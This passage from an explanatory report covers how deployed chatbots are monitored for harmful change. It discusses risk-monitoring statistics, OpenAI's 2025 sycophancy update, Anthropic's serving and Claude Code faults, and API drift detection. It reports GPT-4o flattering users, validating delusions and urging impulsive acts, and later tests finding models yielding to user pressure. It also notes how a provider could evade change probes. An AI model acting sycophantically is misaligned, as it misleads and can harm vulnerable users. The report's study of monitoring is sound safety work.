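The size of a shift is a poor guide to harm in LENS as well. Prompts from Tokyo and California had a MAUVE of 0.54, the same as the average across time, but the models trained on Tokyo's prompts lost 77% of their comparisons on California's, compared with 44% for shifts over time. LENS also measured perplexity, which is how poorly a model predicts the new prompts. By that measure, two different user groups were slightly more alike than two random samples of WildChat, so a monitor that tracked perplexity would have detected no shift between user groups, even though the loss rate between them was 87%.

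### Prediction-powered risk monitoring

A monitor for harm needs some information about which answers are wrong. People can supply it, but their time is expensive. A second model can check answers cheaply, but it makes mistakes of its own. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few human labels with many machine labels. At each step, their estimate of the error rate can be written as

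R̂ = H + η(M_U − M_H)

Here H is the error rate people find in the answers they check, and M_H is the rate the machine finds in the same answers. M_U is the rate the machine finds in a larger set of answers that no person has checked. The number η sets how much the estimate relies on the machine.

Suppose staff at the shop check 50 refund decisions and find six wrong (12%). The machine marks four of those six as wrong and none of the other 44 (8% of the sample), and it marks 10% of another 1,000 decisions as wrong. With η = 1, the estimate is 12% + (10% − 8%) = 14%. The machine missed a third of the errors in the checked sample, but this doesn't bias the estimate, because on average it misses the same share in both sets, so the misses cancel out. Adding the machine's labels to the human ones reduces the standard error from 4.6 percentage points to 2.9. A poor labeller can make the estimate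 less precise, so the method lowers η when the machine's past labels have predicted the human ones poorly.

The monitor then averages these estimates over all the steps since deployment. It calculates a lower bound L_t on the true average error rate up to step t, and an upper bound U_0 on the error rate before deployment. It raises an alarm when

L_t > U_0 + ε

where ε is the increase that the operator is willing to tolerate. A harmless change in the prompts leaves the error rate where it was and should not trigger an alarm.

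A CUSUM chart will eventually give a false alarm, but Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on the probability that their monitor ever gives one, however long it runs. That limit is δ_S + δ_T, the sum of the probabilities that the upper and lower bounds fail. They set it to 25% in most of their experiments, which would be high for a system where each false alarm takes the chatbot offline.

The guarantee is called "assumption-free" because it holds regardless of how accurate the machine labeller is or how the traffic changes, but it does have other conditions. The error score must lie between 0 and 1, and the examples at each step must be independent draws from that step's traffic. Every step needs at least one true label, and the checked and unchecked answers must come from the same population. An operator could easily break this last condition, for instance by having staff check only the conversations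 that customers had complained about. Conversations also become less independent when users learn from a chatbot's earlier replies.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2-VL-2B, a two-billion-parameter model, as it answered questions from five public benchmarks. At each step the monitor received one question with its correct answer and 15 without. From step 200 they added harder questions, chosen because another model had got them wrong. The average error rate crossed the limit at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500, compared with 530 for a monitor that used only the questions with correct answers. The quality of the labeller made a larger difference: the alarm came on average at step 509 with a weak three-billion-parameter model and at step 450 with GPT-4.1. In a separate test with increasingly noisy images, a monitor given no correct answers never raised an alarm during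 the trial.

Machine labels shortened the wait after the crossing from about 250 steps to 220, or to 170 with the best labeller. The gain is useful but modest, and the experiment used benchmark questions rather than a real change of users. Part of the remaining delay comes from averaging over the whole period since deployment. Suppose the tolerance is five points, and the shop's error rate stays at 10% for a year and then jumps to 20%. The average would take another year to reach the 15% threshold, even if the monitor detected every error. Restarting the average each month would shorten the wait, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

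### Privacy limits and missing user data

An overall error rate can also hide harm to a small group. If the error rate rises from 10% to 40% for 5% of users and stays the same for everyone else, the overall rate rises by only 1.5 points. An operator can detect this only if it can identify the group's members. If it already knew who they were, it could estimate the group's normal 10% error rate to within five points by checking about 140 of their conversations. If staff learned who was a member only as they checked each conversation, they would need about 2,800 random checks to find that many.

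Many chatbots collect no such information, and LENS had to use proxies. A whole office may share an IP address, and one person may use several. LENS also grouped people only by when they arrived and how much they wrote, so its groups can't show whether a model became worse for older people or for those with limited English. It left out late arrivals who wrote little because they had sent too few prompts to analyse, though a product's newest customers will often fit that description. Seegmiller and Preum also started from a version of WildChat without toxic conversations or messages containing personal information, so LENS could not have measured an increase in either.

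Privacy rules can bias the labels too. Suppose staff may read conversations only from users who consent, half of users do, and 10% of answers are wrong in both groups. The machine labeller catches every error for consenting users but only half of the errors for the rest, who may ask about more sensitive matters. Staff and the machine both find an error rate of 10% in the checked conversations, while the machine finds 7.5% in a sample from all users. With η = 1, the formula gives 10% + (7.5% − 10%) = 7.5%, below the true rate of 10%. More labels from consenting users would not correct this.

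Deleting old conversations also makes slow change harder to detect, because detecting it requires a fixed reference. If the shop must delete messages after 30 days, it cannot compare December's messages directly with January's. It could sort January's messages into clusters and keep only the counts. But clusters made from messages about clothes may not fit questions about laptops, and the program would assign those questions to the nearest old cluster.

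## ChatGPT's 2025 sycophancy update and the growth of personal advice

Flattery, which the LENS comparisons did not measure, became a public problem for ChatGPT in April 2025. An update to GPT‑4o, then the chatbot's main model, made it noticeably more sycophantic, or inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. Besides praising them, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

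The model changed in two days, while the use of ChatGPT for personal advice had grown over about a year. That growth made the model's sycophancy more serious, because flattery can do more damage to someone deciding whether to leave a marriage than to someone polishing an email. In the notation B = f(M, S, C), the update altered M and the new uses altered C, and OpenAI could reverse only the change to M.

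### The update of 24–28 April

The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In the last stage of training, OpenAI has a model answer prompts, scores the answers with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

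The offline evaluations, which use stored test questions on subjects such as maths and coding, generally looked good. The safety evaluations mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes questions about suicide or health. No deployment evaluation tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI's research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the launch process. In an A/B test, which compares two versions on live users, the small group with the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI decided to give the users' reaction more weight.

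Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in its hands-on testing, and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. A New York Times investigation, reprinted by Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, cites three employees who said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem of sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI had more evidence than a vague feeling. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the software developer Simon Willison argued that the biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers.

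The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI monitored early usage and feedback for two days and concluded by Sunday that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. The detection delay was short, about three days. But people went on asking the restored version, from March, for personal advice, and it had sycophancy problems of its own, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*.

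### Why users' ratings missed the fault

A rating shows whether a user liked an answer, and users can like a bad one. Suppose one in five of the shop's refund requests deserves a refusal, and customers give a thumbs-up to 80% of approvals but only 30% of refusals. A chatbot that decides every request correctly gets a thumbs-up 70% of the time, while one that approves everything gets 80%. An A/B test based on these ratings would favour the second chatbot, and adding more customers would only make that result more certain, because the test does not measure whether the decisions are right.

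OpenAI had also trained the update on thumbs ratings and then used them as one of the measures in its A/B test. A model that had learned to earn a thumbs-up was likely to do well on that measure, whatever else it had learned. Usage figures have a similar weakness. Employees told the Times that people were more likely to return to the new version daily, but people may return to a chatbot because it flatters them.

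Experiments give some support to the idea that users reward flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones, in both hypothetical cases and live conversations. They also trusted the sycophantic model's competence and integrity more.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found a limit to this preference. They had 1,500 participants make decisions in 30 kinds of task, such as investing money or forecasting the stock market. Their ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for a participant's initial leaning than against it. When they prompted it to be more sycophantic, participants found it less useful and less enjoyable. The two results are compatible if people like some flattery but not too much. Conlon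 and Schwardmann also found that talking to the ordinary chatbot moved people away from their initial leanings on average, so sycophantic advice is not always harmful. But their tasks were mostly economic decisions, and people in distress may respond differently.

Such a limit would help explain why OpenAI noticed the problem so quickly after launch. The Decoder describes a massive backlash against the absurd flattery. Users can describe in a complaint a pattern they have seen across many answers, while a thumbs-up or thumbs-down applies to only one. A milder version of the fault might have pleased users without provoking any backlash, and then neither ratings nor complaints would have exposed it.

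### How people's use of ChatGPT changed

In its May 2025 account, OpenAI wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than it had seen even a year earlier, but it gave no figures. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), published that September, provided better data from messages sent between May 2024 and June 2025. Several of the researchers worked at OpenAI. According to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, their sample contained 1.58 million messages from more than 1.1 million conversations. It covered only logged-in adults on consumer plans. A language model sorted each message by topic, by purpose and by whether it concerned work, so no person had to read it.

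Over roughly a year, the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to more than 70%, as work messages more than tripled and other messages grew about eightfold. Most of the growth in non-work messages came from existing users changing their habits rather than new users. The user base changed too. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that, among users whose first names suggested a gender, the share with typically feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025. By May 2025, adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest.

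These figures support OpenAI's claim only indirectly, because "unrelated to work" includes recipes and football scores as well as personal advice. But total messages grew more than fivefold, so a topic whose share stayed the same would also have grown more than fivefold.

More direct evidence comes from users' own chat histories. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in a paper also called *How People Use ChatGPT*, collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They compared the first three active months of 449 long-term users with their last three, a median of 20 months apart. The share of conversations in which users mainly expressed themselves, by sharing emotions, statements or reflections, rose by 13.7 percentage points. It rose for 81% of these users, so an influx of new users cannot explain the change. The participants were online gig workers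 willing to sell their histories, and they may not be typical of their countries.

In OpenAI's summary, 11% of messages were "Expressing", while Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that it made up about a fifth of conversations by the end of their study period. The two numbers are not comparable because OpenAI counted messages that neither asked for information nor requested a task, whereas Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used a narrower definition and classified whole conversations by their most common kind of message.

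### What a small share of messages means

One objection is that OpenAI could reasonably have spent its testing effort elsewhere, because personal advice is so rare. Chatterji and colleagues found that only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection, and UNU's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* cites that figure in calling it a myth that AI is becoming people's therapist and companion.

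Even a small percentage of ChatGPT's traffic is a large number of messages. Chatterji and colleagues report that users were sending 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, and 1.9% of that is about 340 million.

The 1.9% also leaves out much personal advice, because the classifier gave each message a single topic. A question about a frightening symptom would probably count as practical guidance or information. A member of Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's team read 400 expressive conversations in full and found that nearly all also included a request for information, advice or help with a task. One user in India described a long-distance relationship at length and then asked whether the age gap was acceptable there.

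The rarest conversations can also be the most serious. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published in October, OpenAI estimated the share of users who showed possible signs of three problems. The table converts these shares into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users. OpenAI's chief executive gave that figure the same month, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026).

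| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

(The message figure for suicide also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. Some people belong in more than one row, so the rows cannot be added up.)

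The shares of users are three to seven times the shares of messages, so the choice of denominator greatly affects the result. The estimates are also sensitive to detection errors. Suppose that 0.025% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and that a detector catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else. It would flag 0.07% of users, and more than two-thirds of them would be false alarms. The true number would be 200,000 people a week. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved. Because the estimates come from an initial analysis, they do not show whether distress was becoming more common among users.

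Even so, a topic's share of traffic is a poor guide to whether it needs testing. Testing priorities should depend on how many people are affected, how likely a bad answer is and how much harm it would do. OpenAI's offline evaluations covered programming, though it made up only 4.2% of messages. Users also often discover bad code when it fails to run, but someone who receives flattering advice about a marriage may never learn that it was bad.

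A test set that mirrors the traffic would barely cover the rare cases. Among 1,000 random messages, about 19 would concern relationships, and the chance that even one would show signs of psychosis or mania would be only one in ten. Collecting 100 messages with such signs would require sampling about a million. Testers therefore have to seek out or write such conversations, which they will do only if they know that people use the system this way and that it matters.

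### What OpenAI changed, and what later tests found

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned a test phase with volunteers and said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 but did not announce until October that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests. An updated GPT-5, which OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) dates to 3 October, behaved as intended in 97% of difficult conversations about emotional reliance, compared with 50% for the August version. In conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, the score rose from 27% to 92%. OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases, so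 these scores do not describe ordinary use, but they suggest that the August model had weaknesses that the later tests could have caught before launch.

OpenAI used the same written definitions of good behaviour to train the model and to score it, so the model may have scored well partly because it had learned those definitions. Outside clinicians provided a partial check, judging that the updated GPT-5 gave 42% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o in conversations about emotional reliance. Across all the mental health topics, the clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

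Kirgis and colleagues independently tested OpenAI's models in 20-turn conversations, with another language model playing a user drifting into conspiracy theories or delusions. Research assistants copied the messages into the ChatGPT app by hand, and the team ran the same scenarios through OpenAI's API. In the app, GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5. But GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic act per turn. The study is small, with 14 conversations for each model in the app and 14 through the API, and the human graders agreed only moderately.

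GPT-4o behaved almost twice as badly through the endpoint as in the app, even though OpenAI offered that endpoint for evaluating the app's model. In August, the GPT-5 endpoint showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour, but by early October the balance had reversed, possibly because of the update of 3 October. A sycophancy test from August would have been badly out of date by then, and one run only through the endpoint could have been misleading about the app.

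Newer models are still sycophantic. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight models in September 2026 with a simulated user who pressed for a preferred answer over five messages. The models gave in to some degree in 26% to 64% of the 390 sycophancy scenarios, and OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra did so in 27%. About a third of the failures were severe. These rates are probably higher than in everyday use, because the researchers designed the scenarios to sustain pressure and favoured ones that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the eight models, had already failed. Because 94% of the failures came after the model's first reply, a launch test that used only single questions would have missed nearly all of them.

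A model could also pass a launch test that measures only sycophancy and still respond poorly to users' feelings. When Pulipaka and colleagues instructed GPT-6-Astra to put accuracy first, its sycophancy failures fell from 27% to 3%, but its failures in a separate set of 110 scenarios about responding to users' feelings rose from 1% to 15%, typically because it ignored or misrepresented what the user had shared. Instructing it to be both accurate and warm cut sycophancy failures to 8% without raising failures in the second set, although the researchers had tuned this prompt to their own scoring rules. FIGS does not cover relationships that last over many sessions, where emotional reliance would be most likely to develop.

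## Canary tests of Claude and of 189 model endpoints

Operators rerun canary evaluations on a live system to catch faults that appear after launch. Anthropic, which develops Claude, was already running regular evaluations when Claude's answers got worse in August 2025 and again in March 2026, but users noticed first both times. In both cases, the faults were in the software that ran the model or surrounded it, not in the model's weights.

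In April 2024, when users said that Claude 3 had got worse since its launch, Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that every server loaded the same fixed model file and ran the same software. He said Anthropic saw nowhere that "drift could happen" (Willison, 2024). In August 2025, Willison (2025) still thought that such complaints often turned out to be unfounded. The file may well have stayed the same, but Anthropic also updates the software that runs it on Amazon, Nvidia and Google chips, and an update can change the answers.

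### Three serving faults in August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the first decline to three separate faults that overlapped in late August.

| Fault | Model | Began | Fix or rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | 4 September |
| Stray characters in the output | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 | 25 August | 28 August |
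| Stray characters in the output | Sonnet 4 | 25 August | 2 September |
| The likeliest word dropped out | Haiku 3.5 | 25–26 August | 4 September |
| The likeliest word dropped out | Opus 3 | 25–26 August | 12 September |

(The fix for the first fault did not reach every platform until 18 September.)

The first fault sent some ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for a coming feature, a context window of a million tokens (words or pieces of words). It affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic misdirected many more, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. Among customers who bought the same model through Amazon or Google, the share peaked at 0.18% at Amazon and was under 0.0004% at Google.

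About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Even a small share of misrouted requests can affect many users. Someone who sends 50 unrelated requests, each with a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, has a 33% chance of at least one error. Routing was also "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users got a long run of bad answers while others got none.

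The second fault came from a wrong setting on the servers with Google's chips. The error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, or code contained obvious syntax errors. In its first notice, which Willison quotes, Anthropic reported 56.5 hours of degraded answers from Opus 4.1 and said it had rolled back the update for that model. The dates match those of the second fault, which continued in Sonnet 4 for another five days.

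The third fault affected how Claude picks each token, which it does by calculating a probability for every possible next token and then choosing at random among the most likely. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software sometimes lost the most likely token because different steps of the calculation rounded numbers differently, and it added a workaround. In August 2025, its engineers fixed the rounding and removed the workaround. This exposed a bug in a fast, approximate method of finding the most likely tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. The bug came and went depending on how many requests a chip was handling together and whether debugging tools were running, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic switched to an exact method, which is slightly slower.

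Anthropic's engineers had run benchmarks and safety evaluations, spot-checked the changes and released them first to small canary groups. The company says these checks missed the problems because its evaluations were too noisy and because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores only the final answer can miss it. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected them with that day's change in traffic.

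Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, better debugging tools and continuous tests on the production system. It also added a check for unexpected characters before each release. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a sceptical programmer, Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which check small pieces of code directly. His criticism is fair for the third fault, because an engineer can check whether a function returns the most likely token without querying Claude, though the check would have to cover the particular loads at which the function failed.

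### How many questions a canary needs

A rough calculation shows why an ordinary benchmark would struggle with the first fault. The numbers are an illustration, since Anthropic did not publish how much quality a misrouted request lost. Suppose that a healthy model answers a share p₁ of test questions correctly and a faulty one a share p₂. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, a tester needs about

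n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

questions for each version. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance.

| Fault | Scores compared | Questions per version |
|---|---|---|
| Every request gets slightly worse | 80% and 77% | 2,940 |
| 0.8% of requests lose 20 points | 80% and 79.84% | 980,000 |
| 16% of requests lose 20 points | 80% and 76.8% | 2,600 |
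| The same 20-point loss, affected requests only | 80% and 60% | 79 |

The fault affected 0.8% of requests for more than three weeks, too few for any realistic benchmark to detect from the overall score. A canary release would have had the same difficulty. If a canary group had sent 10,000 requests, about 80 would have been misrouted, and the overall success rate would have fallen by less than a fifth of a percentage point. A benchmark of ordinary size could have detected the fault at its peak, when it affected 16% of requests, but that peak lasted about an hour.

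The last row of the table shows the value of testing each slice of traffic separately. Engineers can compare servers if they record which one answered each test question. Of about 9,900 ordinary test requests, 79 would reach the wrong servers by chance, and that total is a hundredth of the number needed without the records. The requests have to be separate conversations, because with sticky routing ten messages in one conversation give little more than one random draw of a server. Checking many slices also creates more chances of a false alarm. To keep the overall risk of one at 5% across 20 slices, each slice would need about 150 questions instead of 79, or 3,000 per version in total.

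Slices help only if they match the fault, though. The mistake was in matching requests to servers, so a test that sent each group of servers the kind of request it was built for might have passed everywhere. This is a good reason for Anthropic to test the production system itself, including its routing, as it has promised.

Pairing is another way to save questions. Instead of giving each version its own sample, the tester gives both versions the same questions and looks at those that only one of them gets right. Let d be the share of such questions and δ the difference in score. The tester now needs about

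n = 7.85 × (d − δ²) / δ²

questions. For the fall from 80% to 77%, that is about 430 if the versions disagree on 5% of questions and 860 if they disagree on 10%, compared with 2,940 without pairing. The saving arises because a question that both versions find easy, or both find impossible, no longer adds noise.

For the fault at 0.8%, pairing would cut the number of questions needed from 980,000 to about 4,900 if the model were otherwise perfectly repeatable. Language models are not, and if ordinary randomness makes two runs disagree on 5% of questions, the number rises to about 150,000. Asking each question several times and averaging the scores would reduce the noise but would require more runs.

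Looking for a symptom that a healthy system never shows can require far less testing. If the second fault put Thai characters into one English answer in a thousand, 3,000 answers would have a 95% chance of containing at least one such case, which would be enough to start an investigation. The benchmark score might not change. But somebody must think of the symptom first, and Anthropic added its character check after the fault.

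### Three changes to Claude Code in March and April 2026

The second decline affected Claude Code and two related products, but not programs that called the models directly through Anthropic's API. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, again attributes the decline to three separate changes, this time all in the scaffolding. The company does not say what share of traffic each change affected.

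On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, a setting for how long the model thinks before it acts, from high to medium. Some users had been waiting so long that the program appeared frozen. Anthropic's tests had shown that medium effort was slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks, so in this case the tests detected the loss, but the company misjudged how much it mattered. Users soon complained that the tool felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most people kept the default, and the company reversed the change on 7 April.

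An average score can hide a large loss on a few hard tasks, just as an overall error rate can hide harm to a small group of users. Some of the angriest complaints were about hard tasks. Fortune (2026) reports that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called the tool unusable for complex engineering. LeadDev describes a widely read analysis, attributed to AMD's Stella Laurenzo, which argued that Claude had moved away from a "research-first" approach.

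The second change, on 26 March, was meant to save users money. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, to reduce the text it had to reprocess. Because of a bug, it also deleted older reasoning at every later step and kept only the latest block. Claude could still access the files it had edited but no longer had access to its reasons for editing them, and it became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic believes the bug also explains separate complaints about usage limits running out too quickly.

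This bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had sat idle, which a test suite that runs without a break never produces. A change in how the program displayed reasoning also happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, and an internal experiment with message queues made it even harder to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April. It later had two of its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see the other relevant code, and Opus 4.6 did not.

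The third change was a line in the system prompt. Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy, so Anthropic told it to use no more than 25 words between tool calls and no more than 100 in its final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of tests showed no decline, and Anthropic released the line with the new model on 16 April. During the investigation, engineers removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

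If the drop was three points from a score near 80%, an unpaired comparison with 500 questions per version would have had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting it. Running more evaluations makes detection more likely but also produces more false alarms. With 20 unrelated evaluations at the 5% level, the chance that at least one shows a difference by luck is 64%. Anthropic does not say how many it ran. Luck is a less likely explanation because scores on the same evaluation fell for two models.

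Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March but at first could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. The three changes affected different users at different times, which made the decline look broad and inconsistent. On 14 April, Fortune (2026) reported anger at the company's perceived lack of transparency. Anthropic gave its full explanation on 23 April, seven weeks after the first change.

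InfoQ (2026) concludes that Anthropic's evaluations and staff use failed to catch any of the three problems. That is a little harsh for the first problem, because the tests measured the loss and the company chose to accept it. But staff often used a different build of Claude Code from the public one, and Anthropic now wants more of them to use the public build. It also promised to run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever the system prompt changes. It will release changes that might make the model less capable gradually, with a waiting period for problems to show up.

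Gradual release would help most with a fault like the second one because real users, unlike test scripts, leave sessions idle. Anthropic would still have to compare the right users. Idle sessions may be a small part of the traffic, in which case the same calculation applies as for the 0.8% fault.

### The 2023 dispute over ChatGPT

Unlike its engineers, a model provider's customers can't see which server answered or what changed that day. They can only send questions and compare the answers. The best-known early attempt to do this was *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), in which Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's models. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 98% to 2%, and the share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

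The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that the study had confused a change in behaviour with a loss of capability. Every number in the first test was prime, so a model that always answers "prime" would score 100% and one that always answers "not prime" would score zero, though neither can tell primes from other numbers. Many of the June programs failed only because the model put formatting marks around the code and the test did not remove them.

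The reply was right about the headline figures, but accuracy still fell when Chen, Zaharia and Zou added numbers that were not prime. It went from 84% to 51%, about what a model would score by always giving the same answer on an even mix of primes and non-primes. A customer whose software ran GPT-4's code automatically would also have had a broken product in June, however capable the model was. A canary evaluation can show that behaviour has changed, but finding out whether the model has lost an ability requires trying other prompts and reading the answers.

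*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* points out that the study compared versions OpenAI had openly labelled as different, and that a change is harder to detect when the name stays the same. Detecting such a change requires frequent tests, and benchmarks are expensive to repeat. One volunteer project, DailyBench, tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

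### Log-probability tracking with a single token

Some providers return log-probabilities with the text. These are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely next tokens, and they contain far more information than the token itself. If the probability of a model's preferred word falls from 60% to 50%, a customer would need many answers to notice the change from the text alone, but could see it immediately in the log-probabilities.

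*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* uses the simplest test imaginable. The researchers send the single letter "x", ask for one token and record the log-probabilities of the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens. The values fluctuate even when nobody has changed anything, because a chip handles several customers' requests together and successive requests may reach different chips. The test therefore compares averages. If aᵢ is the average log-probability of token i in the first set of replies, bᵢ the average in the second set and n the number of different tokens, the statistic is

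S = (|a₁ − b₁| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n

When a token is missing from a reply, the test gives it the lowest value in that reply.

Suppose three tokens average −0.5, −1.5 and −3.0 in one set and −0.8, −1.2 and −4.2 in the other. The differences are 0.3, 0.3 and 1.2, so their mean, S, is 0.6. The third token, whose probability fell from 5% to 1.5%, contributes the most. S gives every token equal weight, so it can be large even when the words users see hardly change.

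The test compares S with its values under random regroupings of the replies, as the MMD test does with messages, to check whether S is larger than chance would produce. In the laboratory, the researchers made 290 altered copies of five small open models by training them a little further, deleting some of their weights or adding noise. With ten replies on each side, the test separated altered from unaltered models with an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.88 for a set of 100 algebra questions. It could detect a single step of further training, although every method had difficulty detecting a light form of training called LoRA. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year with this test and $332 with the algebra questions.

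The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. Their field alarm rule compared the latest 24 replies with the previous 24 and flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its own recent average. An S of 1.0 means the tokens' probabilities had changed by a factor of 2.7 on average, so the rule ignored many shifts that the laboratory test would have detected. The high threshold limited false alarms when nobody knew which endpoints had really changed.

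The tests found 37 suspected changes on 29 of the 189 endpoints, an average of 0.86 changes per endpoint per year across all endpoints. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and many companies host, accounted for 34 of the changes, partly because most of the endpoints served such models. The seven providers other than OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure had 152 of the endpoints and 34 of the changes. Their rate was also higher, at about 1.1 changes per endpoint per year, compared with 0.3 for those three. The 19 OpenAI endpoints showed no changes.

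The changes are still only suspected. The researchers wrote to four providers. Two did not answer, and two said they could not share details, though one of these, Nebius, added that it makes changes regularly. Publishing a model's weights evidently does not guarantee a stable service, since the host can still store the weights at lower precision, update its software or add a system prompt.

The method has its own limitations. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned log-probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI began refusing requests for fewer than 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, which blocked the cheapest form of the test there. A dishonest provider could also recognise the prompt "x" and answer it from an old copy of the model.

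The field rule compares each day with the day before, so it has the same weakness as the refreshed hospital baseline. It might never be triggered by a host that moved its customers to a new version over several weeks. The rule is also poorly suited to faults that affect few requests. With 24 probes a day and a fault on 0.8% of requests, there is about an 18% chance that at least one probe encounters the fault, and averaging that reply with 23 normal ones would dilute its effect. Anthropic was not among the ten providers, but a monitor of this kind would probably have missed the first weeks of its routing fault. It could not have detected the Claude Code changes, because the API worked normally throughout.

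### Tests that need only the text

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detect model changes without using log-probabilities. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses tokens, to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely one. Then they look for "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied. Rounding and other small disturbances decide between them, so the same prompt sometimes produces one token and sometimes the other. Almost any change to the model breaks the tie.

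A little mathematics explains why this is so sensitive. If g is the gap between the scores of two leading tokens and T is the temperature, the model chooses the first with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−g/T))

At a tie, this probability is 50%. If a small update moves the gap to 0.01, the probability at a temperature of 1 becomes 50.25%, a change that would take hundreds of thousands of answers to detect. At a temperature of 0.001, it becomes 99.995%, and a handful of identical answers is enough to reveal the change. For an ordinary prompt with a clear favourite, lowering the temperature makes the change harder to detect, because the model gives the same answer before and after the update.

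Finding border inputs takes only trial and error. The researchers sent each short prompt three times and kept the prompts whose answers varied. They found at least one border input for 78% of 131 endpoints. A border input for one model is usually useless for another, so each model needs its own search.

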